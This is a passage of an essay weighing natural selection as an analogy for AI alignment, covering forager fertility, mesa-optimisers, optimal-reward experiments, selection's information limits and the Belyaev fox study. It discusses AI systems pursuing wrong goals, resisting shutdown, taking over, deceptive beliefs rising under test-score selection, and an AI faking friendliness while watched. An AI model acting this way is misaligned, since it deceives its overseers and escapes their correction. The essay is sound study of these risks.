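Foragers wanted few children because they had to carry small ones from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, while farmers wanted many because they could put them to work early. Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, a couple with one child today may be weighing the same things their ancestors weighed and deciding much as foragers did. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 poll that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent neither had any nor wanted any.

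Critics in the comments objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. One suspected that the Ayoreo figure was an extreme case. Another pointed out that forager societies did not have fertility below replacement, as most countries now do. This last objection is the strongest, because a people that lasts for thousands of years must, on average, have replaced itself, however many infants it killed. Today the same weighing of costs can lead couples to have only one or two children, generation after generation, in which case the desires that once sustained the population no longer do so.

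In response to these comments, Sotala distinguished a weak and a strong form of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak form, that a desire that selection produced for one purpose keeps operating when circumstances change, and its results may then depart from that purpose by some unknown amount, but he rejects the strong form, that human history shows the departure will be drastic.

His main opponent in the exchange answered that pessimists need only the weak form. Some desires, like curiosity or the fear of death, don't specify any particular behaviour, and people reason from them to actions that nobody has taken before. For most of history nobody could set out to eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people eradicated smallpox without having acquired any new desire. An AI with an equally general goal could change its behaviour just as abruptly.

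Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood the campaign against smallpox. They hated disease, and a story about magicians who got rid of one would have made sense to them, even if they wondered why the magicians also cured other tribes. If an AI changed its behaviour only in ways its makers would recognise and welcome, nobody would call that a sharp left turn.

Both of them can be right about smallpox. An old desire led to new behaviour, and the people who had that desire were pleased with the result. Ancient people would also have welcomed the end of smallpox, because they shared the desire behind it. The makers of an AI with a slightly wrong desire would not have that reason to welcome what it did, so it matters whether the AI's desire was right to begin with.

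### The success of the species

Cannell thinks this attention to what individuals want is a mistake. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* he argues that only reproductive success matters, and that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, there should be traces, such as ruined cities, of earlier species that became "too intelligent to reproduce", but none have been found.

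In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell adds that selection works by trying out many variants, most of which fail. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever reproduce, so one person's childlessness doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Some people pursue descendants single-mindedly, and a few have risked prison by using their own sperm to conceive children for other people. Cannell argues that if all the ordinary desires stopped leading people to reproduce, the genes of people like these would spread.

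His opponent in the dialogue, who writes as TekhneMakre, objects that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not large populations. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers but slightly lowers reproduction across the whole species, and gene B does the opposite. Gene A will take over and gene B will vanish, even if the species dies out as a result.

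Something like this can happen to plants. In an example Sotala takes from a textbook, some fruit bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. The tree form spreads until the trees are mostly shading one another. Because trunks use energy, the population then bears less fruit than the bushes did.

Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and between species, which is one reason why organisms have defences against genes that spread at their expense. TekhneMakre replies that competition within the species supplied nearly all the optimisation power that built human brains. That seems right, so population size is a doubtful measure of what selection favoured. But shares can't measure whether the species as a whole has succeeded or failed, because they always add up to one, whoever's genes are spreading. This standard can only be applied to individuals,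 by comparing the descendants they have with those they could have had.

The population boom can also be explained without assuming that people wanted descendants. Farming, vaccines and clean water help people get almost anything they want, and population growth was partly a by-product. TekhneMakre therefore looks at what people do once they no longer need children as labour or security, and predicts that humans will eventually score very low on what evolution selected for. Cannell calls this circular because a forecast of failure can't count as historical evidence of failure.

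Cannell is right about forecasts, but birth rates have already fallen by about a third since 1990. The absence of dinosaur cities is also a historical fact, but it is weak evidence, because only one species is known to have built cities, and if ours had died out at that stage, nobody would be here to discuss it. Cannell acknowledges this last problem.

### Traits, molecules and mere existence

Even the phrase "spreading one's genes" is ambiguous, because "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA, which is a molecule, or a unit of inheritance, whatever it consists of. If selection favoured molecules as such, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take very few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their DNA. Making spare copies doesn't produce more offspring that inherit the trait of making them. Selection therefore spreads heritable traits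 rather than molecules, with exceptions such as viruses and the bits of DNA that copy themselves from place to place within a genome.

People do better by this standard. Hardly anyone cares about molecules of DNA, but many people want a future full of people broadly like themselves. Soares's example of silicon children also becomes doubtful, because if they had their parents' character and passed it on to their own children, it isn't obvious that their parents' traits had failed to spread. Turner, in a comment on Soares's essay, observes that the history of selection fits "genomes" and "patterns of information" equally well, because the two had never been separated. The maze with the red doors is ambiguous in the same way, but its builder can say that he meant the doors.

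Counting traits instead of molecules doesn't change the case of donation, however, because a donor passes on his traits along with his DNA. Wanting more people in general is also different from wanting one's own traits to crowd out everyone else's. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, which would be the result of complete success in that competition.

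Katja Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) that people are surprisingly well aligned with the process that made them, if selection is understood in the broadest sense. She grants that people who loved genetic proliferation would be using today's wealth to raise families of fifty. But selection in her sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and "rocks at the bottoms of mountains". She thinks humanity has a fair chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting an extremely long time, which few things could do, though she also sees a large risk that people will destroy themselves first.

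One reply is that selection readily favours individuals who drive their own group to extinction, as happens with gene A. Another is that survival helps with almost any goal, as with the AI that resists being switched off. On that view, humanity's survival would be very weak evidence of what people value.

### Which standard fits an AI developer?

The verdict on humans depends on the standard:

| Standard | Question | Answer so far |
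|---|---|---|
| Individual intention | Do people aim to spread their genes? | Hardly anyone does |
| Individual behaviour | Do they leave as many descendants as they could? | Far fewer, though most have or want children |
| Population size | Are there many humans? | Yes, about 8 billion, with a peak probably due this century |
| Particular drives | Do people still want what selection made their ancestors want? | Mostly, but with different results |

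A commenter on Grace's essay argued that nobody should choose among such standards by looking for the true essence of natural selection. The best one is whichever comes closest to the position of programmers building a powerful AI. (This commenter thought that none came close enough to teach them much.)

By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals, and proposed two terms instead. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it strongly for one thing and it pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if it acts against the goals of an agent that made it. Only the first term can apply to humans and evolution, but both can apply to an AI and its developers, because developers have goals.

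Population size is the poorest match for what developers want. Cannell's underlying thought is sensible, since developers would accept an AI with imperfect motives if its results were excellent and stayed that way. But his good result is an average over many people, most of whom had little power over the rest. He grants that the comparison fails if the first AI to pass some threshold can suddenly take over the world. That would be like one medieval person acquiring magical powers, and the outcome would depend on what that person wanted.

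Sotala prefers to judge by particular drives. He argues that training an AI to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which worked and has lasted. Developers can also keep their criterion the same throughout training, while what selection favoured kept changing, for example from dark wings to light. This is encouraging if the training does instil care for people. But the maze agent that seeks red things also passes Sotala's test, since it has kept the drive that its training gave it.

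The standard of individual behaviour is closest to what developers want. They need an AI that does what they intended in situations they never tested, and the AI's intentions matter to them mainly because they help predict what it will do there. Natural selection has no intentions, so for humans, reproduction has to stand in for the developers' purpose. By this standard, people are a partial failure. Their behaviour promoted reproduction tolerably well as long as their options resembled their ancestors', but they ignored most of the new ways to promote it.

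Soares makes a bolder claim about how much a partial failure would matter in an AI. He expects small differences in values to grow when an agent pursues its goals with great power, because the best outcome by one standard is usually far from the best by another. Turner thinks this proves too much, since it would also apply to a copy of himself that differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. He doubts that the two would become enemies if one gained great power. The copy would presumably buy its coffee and spend everything else as Turner would. Judged by how well they pass on their genes, human parents are a less reassuring example, because the other things they want compete with children for their time and money.

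## Why would selection build minds that want something other than fitness?

For most of human history, a strong desire to spread one's genes would probably have been less useful for spreading them than hunger, lust and affection for babies, because people knew too little to act on it well. If they had known enough, selection would probably have favoured the desire, since people who had it would have used every opportunity to leave descendants, who would have inherited it.

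### Taste buds and screwdrivers

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. An organism executes its adaptations whether or not doing so helps it to reproduce.

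Yudkowsky built an essay on that sentence, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is the taste bud, which detects certain molecules and triggers circuits that make a person want more food of the same kind. Nothing in it refers to calories or reproduction. Yudkowsky writes that nobody who deliberately aimed at genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. One cookie hardly affects how many descendants anyone has, but the point is fair about a lifelong diet. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds did track fitness, people who ate too many cheeseburgers would begin to find lettuce delicious.

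Yudkowsky adds that a Phillips screwdriver does not change shape when its owner meets a flat-head screw. The purpose of turning screws existed only in the designer's mind. The taste bud had no designer, and came from thousands of generations in which people who liked sugar reproduced slightly more.

Executing adaptations is how organisms maximise fitness in familiar surroundings, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar ones. Some readers objected that the two descriptions don't compete, just as a chess computer that executes instructions is still trying to win. But a chess program rates even a position that nobody has ever seen by how likely it is to lead to a win, whereas a man who hears about sperm banks for the first time does not rate them by how many descendants they offer him.

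### Why selection produces planners

However, people don't act only on reflex. They also plan, and Hubinger and colleagues offer an explanation of why an outer optimiser would produce a planner. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a short list of rules covers them all, but life on the savanna presented far more situations than any list could cover.

They put this in a small model. Optimisation power comes in bits, one for each time a process halves the options still under consideration. The outer optimiser has *P* bits to spend. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to produce an agent that can do *x* bits of searching for itself, and the outer optimiser spreads what is left over *N* different situations. The power available in each situation is then:

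(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *P* is 100 bits and that building a planner able to do 10 bits of its own searching uses 60 of them. With 2 situations, the planner gets 40/2 + 10 = 30 bits in each, while an agent with only ready-made responses gets 100/2 = 50. With 20 situations, the planner gets 12 and the other agent gets 5. The model is admittedly crude, but it fits the contrast between plants, which have fairly simple responses, and animals that can work out what to do on the spot.

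Like the maze agent that sought red things instead of doors, a planner can do well in training with the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine several cleaning robots of this kind:

- One likes sweeping dusty floors. It cleans until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
- Another wants dust in its bag. It cleans until it notices the soil in a potted plant.
- Another wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it picks up. It cleans until it learns the truth.

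The robots that like sweeping and collecting dust go wrong when they get new options. The robot that wants less stuff only has to learn a single fact to go wrong. Greater ability can therefore expose a wrong goal even when a robot's surroundings stay the same.

### No concept of fitness, and no timely feedback

Our ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness, because they didn't know it existed. Nothing they saw or heard would have let them infer DNA, or how their actions affected its spread. For them to want fitness, selection would have had to build the whole concept into them through their genes. Pain and sweetness are much easier for genes to specify, since they depend directly on what the senses detect.

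This explains why people don't want to spread their genes, but it does not fully explain why they don't want descendants above all else. People have always known what babies are, so they could have wanted as many surviving grandchildren as possible without knowing any biology, and that desire would have come close to wanting fitness.

A mind that wanted fitness itself would have to reason about how its actions affect reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues describe a child in a world of people who care only about reproduction. To see why she should avoid stubbing her toe, she would have to realise that an injury might slightly lower her chance of having children twenty years later. If she dislikes pain, she doesn't need to make that calculation and can't get it wrong. They call this "pre-computation" because many generations of selection have already linked toe damage to pain, so the child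 only has to work out how to avoid hurting herself.

An animal cannot easily learn from experience which behaviours increase its fitness. A woman who eats three meals a day will eat more than 20,000 in the two decades before her last child is born, and she may have five children. Even if every birth came with a burst of pleasure, she could not tell which meals had helped. Learning how to choose a mate is harder still. Many invertebrates die before they see their young, so they can learn nothing from how the young turn out. Animals that mate with close relatives tend to have less healthy offspring, but most cannot notice the connection. They avoid incest anyway, because those that didn't left fewer descendants.

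Lacking the concept of fitness and getting late feedback on it are separate obstacles. A modern biologist has the concept, but she still could not learn to eat well from how many grandchildren she has, because she would find out decades too late.

### Choosing a reward for a learner

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated evolution and learning together. Their creatures lived in a virtual world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each had one neural network that controlled its movements and another that rated its situation. The genes fixed the rating network for life but set only the movement network's initial state. The movement network then learned to bring about highly rated situations.

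The virtual world supplied no rewards, so creatures learned from the ratings they inherited. Learning magnified the effects of those ratings, good or bad. A creature that inherited a high rating for carnivores became better and better at running towards them. Over many generations, creatures with more useful ratings replaced those drawn to carnivores, and quickly learned to survive well.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, remark that this work lacked a theoretical framework, and they supply one. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward *R* that leads to the highest average fitness when an agent learns from it:

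*R*\* = arg max<sub>*R*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of one life, in which an agent learns from *R* in an environment drawn at random from some range. *F*(*h*) is the fitness that the life achieves, and E is the average over environments and chance events. Each agent searches during its lifetime for behaviour that earns reward. In an outer search, a designer or natural selection compares rewards by the fitness of the agents that learn from them. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness, and the question is whether it does better.

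To find out, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners changed from one life to the next but not within a life. The agent gained a point of fitness each time it ate. Drinking earned no points, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent had 75,000 steps in which to learn.

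They tried 3,240 rewards that depended on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was nearly always hungry, so the top row mattered most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although water adds nothing to fitness. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so much that they neglected to eat.

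Given a long enough life, an agent rewarded only for food could in principle have learned for itself that water was useful, but the penalty for thirst saved time. Rewards can also prepare an agent for benefits it has never experienced. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe another experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which two boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life and then always contained food when closed. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for half-open boxes than for most other situations. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, in what looked like play, and were ready to get the food when it appeared.

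### Goals that make up for limited ability

A reward other than fitness helps because agents have short lives and imperfect minds. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by varying an agent's ability. The agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The paper compared a reward for eating worms with one that also favoured actions the agent had not taken recently.

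The choice of reward made no difference to an agent that could not plan, because it moved at random. An agent that could look eight moves ahead could always plan a route to the worm, so a reward for worms alone was already the best. For agents with foresight between these extremes, a taste for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra moves of foresight.

They then gave the agent unlimited foresight but hid the worm until the agent reached it. The agent's model of the world also had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. Converted to worms per 10,000 steps, the results were:

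| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.1 |
| Rewarded for worms and novelty | 745 |
| Keeps track of the corridors it has searched | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for its designer's goal did far worse than one with no reward, because it kept predicting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

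Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about people from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better wanting as many descendants as possible than wanting food and sex. For an agent without that understanding, desires for intermediate steps like these have evolutionary value.

Such substitutes can still work after some changes in the environment. In another of their worlds, Sorg and colleagues gave an agent a dark room where it could not tell its location. The best reward for that world made the agent avoid places where its predictions kept failing. They then used the same reward in a world where a giant fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step, close to the 0.081 it ate with the best reward found for the windy world and far more than the 0.034 it ate with a reward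 for worms alone. Both worlds were tiny, though, and caused the agent similar problems.

A closer parallel to human history would be an agent that kept its old reward while its abilities improved. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this, since they chose a new reward for each level of foresight. An agent with a strong taste for novelty would presumably keep exploring even after it had learned to see every worm and plan a route to it, so it would eat fewer worms. If it could also reflect on its goals, it might regard exploring as part of what makes life worth living, as many people do.

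### When the criterion is a test score

In these experiments, fitness was by definition what the designer wanted. AI developers have no such measure. They select models partly by test scores, so the selection criterion may differ from what they want, and an AI's goals may also differ from that criterion.

Eicher (2026) simulated this second problem in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model in a population carries a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher average scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, though nothing in the simulation plans to deceive anyone.

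Deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but score well on tests, spread when test scores are a poor guide to value. In the simplest version of the model, if scores and values are unrelated, the share of beliefs that are deceptive rises from a quarter to about 35 per cent. Selection removes low-scoring beliefs, whether harmful or helpful, so deceptive ones make up a larger share of the rest. If scores match values perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain.

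In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from a helpful group, a neutral group and a deceptive group that scored as well on average as the helpful one. When 10 per cent of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive group, 32 per cent of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Part of that rise may come from counting some beliefs from the neutral group as deceptive, because they also score above zero and do slight harm. Eicher also assumed the test's weakness, rather than discovering it, by giving harmful and helpful beliefs the same average score.

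Random changes to the beliefs made scores and true values diverge further. Under strong selection, the average score rose to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without such changes, while the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher then tried some remedies. Adding test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when this was the only remedy. Making the evaluators gradually better at recognising value reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Only a combination of both remedies with random changes reduced deception (by 9 percentage points) and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher treats lower scores as a commercial cost, but they are no loss for safety if the missing points had rewarded deceptive beliefs.

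### Did genes solve an alignment problem?

An evolutionary psychologist can argue that something like an alignment problem arose between genes and brains more than 500 million years ago, when complex brains appeared, and that evolution has solved it fairly well in millions of species. Genes are extremely slow and simple compared with the brains they help to build, as people may one day be compared with superintelligent AI. Yet most animals spend their days avoiding predators, finding food and mates, and caring for their young, which helps to spread their genes.

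Animals evolved many separate drives instead of one master goal. A general desire for fitness would have had to rely on poor clues to future reproduction, and mutations could easily have damaged it. Rivals could have exploited it with false clues, and the animal could have learned to fool itself. Limited brainpower matters less in this explanation than in the one from Hubinger and colleagues. A German shepherd has about four billion neurons, which might be enough for fairly general planning if such planning were advantageous. But in both explanations, no animal gets feedback on its fitness in time to learn from it.

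Animals alive today descend from those whose drives led them to reproduce, while vast numbers of creatures with worse drives died without offspring. People building a dangerously powerful AI could not risk failing that often. Natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, even those an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures seems to be weak evidence of how hard alignment is. But developers cannot simply copy evolution's method. Most of evolution's successes are also animals that live in surroundings much like their ancestors' and have little power to change them.

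### A sensible design in new conditions

The mismatch between human desires and fitness therefore looks more like a sensible design than a failure, at least for the conditions in which it arose. But the design was vulnerable to changes in those conditions. The optimal reward problem averages fitness over a particular range of environments, and for our ancestors that range contained no supermarkets or sperm banks, so selection did not favour drives that would work well once they existed. People also kept their drives after outgrowing some of the limits that had made those drives useful.

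The mismatch between fitness and what minds want was a sensible design, so a more thorough search makes it more likely. Even a perfect search over rewards would have chosen the dislike of thirst and the taste for novelty. If the mismatch had been a plain failure, it would still have shown that strong selection can miss its target, but developers could hope that a more thorough search would hit it. An agent with such substitute goals would pass its tests because of them, so developers would see no bad results that could alert them to the problem.

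Developers have remedies that natural selection lacked. They can train an AI in environments they expect it to face, although it is hard to foresee those that the AI itself will bring about. They can give faster feedback than reproductive success does, and an AI that has read a great deal of human writing may already have a concept of what they want. All of this should make substitute goals less useful. But substitute goals would keep some advantage until the AI was very capable, and in the experiment on foresight they helped most at intermediate levels of ability, which any AI is likely to pass through as it becomes more capable.

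## How weak an optimiser is natural selection?

Natural selection shapes minds only through differences in how many descendants organisms leave, which is slow and wasteful. If it was too weak to make people want to spread their genes, its failure is little evidence about a process millions of times stronger. Several biologists have tried to measure its optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options.

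### A simple limit

Suppose one animal in 1,024 has some heritable combination of traits, and half of each generation's young survive to breed. Even if every animal with the combination survives, the combination's share of the population can only double each generation, so it needs at least ten generations to become universal. Singling out one option in 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection provides at most one bit per generation.

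More generally, if a fraction *p* of the young survive to breed, the combination's share can grow by a factor of at most 1/*p*, and selection supplies at most

log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits per generation.

Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom 2 survive. The surviving fraction *p* is 1/8, so the limit is 3 bits. He puts the limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit.

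*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. At 25 years a generation, that is 12,000 generations, so if *p* is 1/2, selection has supplied at most 12,000 bits. A text file of that size would hold about 250 words. Those bits had to cover changes in teeth, skin and immune systems as well as changes in desires. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, so selection has supplied less than three bits that could adapt humans to it.

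The true figure could be much lower. The calculation assumes that nobody dies young or stays childless through bad luck, that later generations never reverse earlier changes, and that no selection goes towards removing harmful mutations, though biologists think most of it does. It also assumes that somebody already has the useful combination.

But the limit could be too low, because the calculation assumes that parents pass on the combination whole. In a species that reproduces sexually, children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, and selection can act on many of those genes at once.

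### How biologists revised the limit

The early estimates were close to the simple bound. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, tied the gain in information to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. This gave about 0.29 bits a generation, or some 100 million bits in the 500 million years since complex animals became common. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit from 1995 of log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits for a species in which each pair has *N* offspring. This is the simple bound, since two of the *N* must survive to keep the population steady. Worden argued that sexual reproduction does not change this limit.

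Yudkowsky used the limit to estimate how much meaningful information a human genome can hold. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million each generation, and he assumed that removing each error requires one death. One bit of selection could then protect about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to check this estimate, and the results contradicted it, so he added a warning to the essay. According to LessWrong's summary of the dispute, the mistake was probably the assumption of one death per error. Animals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so a single death can remove many mutations.

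The physicist David MacKay had made much the same point in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If *G* is 10,000, random genomes have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the less fit half of the population dies, the survivors average about 5,040. Sex then reshuffles their genes, so some children are well above the new average and some well below it, and the next round of selection raises the average by about as much again. The gain per generation is of the order of the square root of *G*. At that rate, nearly all 10,000 sites could become good within a few hundred generations, whereas at one bit per generation it would take at least 10,000 generations. Without sex, MacKay's populations gained only about one bit per generation.

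Worden thinks MacKay's model is absurd because the benefits of good genes do not simply add up. A cell's chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, and an eye or a brain fails if its parts do not fit together. Worden calculates how long a fish might need to evolve a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. If the organ evolves in ten stages that each raise fitness by 2 per cent, each stage takes about 130 generations to spread. The organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of about 0.03 bits a generation.

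This calculation assumes that each stage can begin only after the previous one has finished. If several of the changes were useful on their own, they could spread at the same time, and sexual reproduction would combine them in the same animals. The speed of selection therefore depends on how much each useful gene helps without the others, which varies from trait to trait.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes away from what they would be by chance. In one generation, selection can add at most

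*kNC* bits.

Here *N* is the population size, *k* is the number of parents selected for each child (two in sexual reproduction), and *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The early limits were roughly *C*, so the new limit is larger by a factor of about *N*.

The earlier calculations had assumed strong selection, which is inefficient. If only the carriers of one gene may breed, that gene takes over in a single generation, but selection gains only one bit per unit of *C*. Slight advantages at thousands of sites gain far more per unit of *C*, because each one shifts the odds at a site where chance would otherwise decide the outcome. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 such sites. Selection barely affected any single site, maintaining about 0.09 bits at each, but it maintained 88 bits across the genome with a *C* of only 0.0012 bits a generation.

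With a population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the new limit is 600 bits a generation. Hledík and colleagues note that a million generations at this rate could fill a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains. Over the 12,000 generations of *Homo sapiens*, the same rate gives 7.2 million bits, compared with 12,000 at one bit a generation. People who dismiss evolution on the basis of the lower rate may therefore be underestimating it several hundredfold.

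### Genomes, synapses and parameters

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold at most two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Biologists can detect selection on less than 15 per cent of the genome, and that part can hold no more than 900 million bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, which is more than 100,000 for each of those bits.

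Genes therefore cannot list a person's synapses, and researchers disagree about how much genes can specify about concepts people learn later. But genes can specify rules for growth and learning, and a short rule can wire billions of synapses, just as a short program can draw an intricate picture. A basic drive may also need very little information. In the grid world of Singh and colleagues, four numbers specified the best reward, including its useful dislike of thirst.

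Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly at each step, whereas natural selection works only through the genome, as whole animals that do well leave more descendants.

Training can change a trillion parameters at once, but the information in those changes has to come from the training data. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a new model can learn up to 16 bits from each token, and about 3 bits once it predicts text fairly well. A model about the size of GPT-4, trained on some 10 trillion tokens, could therefore receive about 30 trillion bits. That is about four million times even the higher figure for the evolution of *Homo sapiens*.

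### One bit per attempt

After this stage, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. When the reward depends only on whether the attempt passed or failed, each attempt, or episode, yields little information. If the model succeeds with probability *q*, the result is worth on average

−*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*) bits.

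A result provides the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99 times in 100, a result provides only 0.08 bits on average, because success was already expected.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this to training runs. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

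| Shaping process | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Selection on *Homo sapiens*, simple bound | 12,000 |
| Selection on *Homo sapiens*, at the rate in Hledík and colleagues' example | 7.2 million |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million |
| Text prediction by a model about the size of GPT-4 | about 30 trillion |

The comparison is rough because biologists and engineers measure slightly different things and each figure is only an upper bound. But on this measure, pass-or-fail training is much closer to natural selection than to text prediction.

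Thinking Machines also found experimental support for the low figure. Its researchers froze a model's original parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust only a small set of added ones. In the smallest version, a model with 8 billion original parameters and about 3 million added ones learned mathematics as well as it did when they trained the whole network. The method fell behind full training on text datasets that were too large for the added parameters.

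Longer tasks provide even less information per token. A model may write a million tokens before it receives a reward for success or failure, so it gets about a millionth as much information per token as it does from predicting text. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, a model trained only on final outcomes may need a number of rewards that grows exponentially with the length of its answers to improve much on what it could do before. If each correct step is rewarded, that exponential growth disappears. Developers can also reward partial success. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of an online comment.

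This matters for the analogy because the text prediction stage probably supplies most of what a model knows about people, while the reward stage has more influence on what it tries to do. Someone who argues that AI training is millions of times stronger than evolution is mainly describing how the model gets its knowledge.

However, a few bits might be enough to give a knowledgeable model the right goal. If it already has a million concepts, picking out one takes only about 20 bits. But those bits have to distinguish the right concept from the alternatives. In the maze where every door was red, even a million successful runs wouldn't show whether the agent was pursuing doors or red things, though adding a single blue door would provide some evidence. The total number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how well genes or AI training can instil a goal.

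### Breeding for friendliness

Even a small amount of selection can change how animals treat people if breeders select for that behaviour. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, starting with 30 males and 100 females from a commercial fur farm. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). An experimenter offered each pup food and tried to stroke and handle it once a month until it was six or seven months old. The least tame pups fled or bit. The tamest, which the team called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do. The team did not train the foxes. They usually let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed.

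By the simple bound, selection supplied at most 4.3 bits a generation through the fathers and 2.3 through the mothers. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the fox pups were elite, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent. After 40 years and about 45,000 foxes, the share was 70 to 80 per cent. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these.

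Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) criticised the usual account of Belyaev's fox experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. The founding foxes were farm animals whose ancestors came from eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes for fur since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show tame and spotted foxes there decades before the experiment began. This weakens the claim that selection for tameness by itself produced the patches and floppy ears. The rise in tameness over the generations is harder to dispute, but selection probably strengthened tendencies that some of the foxes already had.

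The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He considers animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he thinks it supports a much more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He finds it plausible that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would show both traits across the whole range of things people now do. If the smartest of them then took over the breeding and did it carefully, it might keep working until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive.

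A pessimist can answer that foxes do not know they are being tested. A fox that fears hands will show it when a hand enters its cage. A person who wanted children and knew that only friendly people could have them would have a reason to act friendly whenever a breeder was watching. The breeders would then be selecting partly for friendliness and partly for skill at faking it. Christiano proposes that the friendliest humans do the judging, which helps only if they can tell real friendliness from fake. He also accepts that the method would fail at some level of ability, so the dispute is about how high that level is, which no experiment on foxes could settle.

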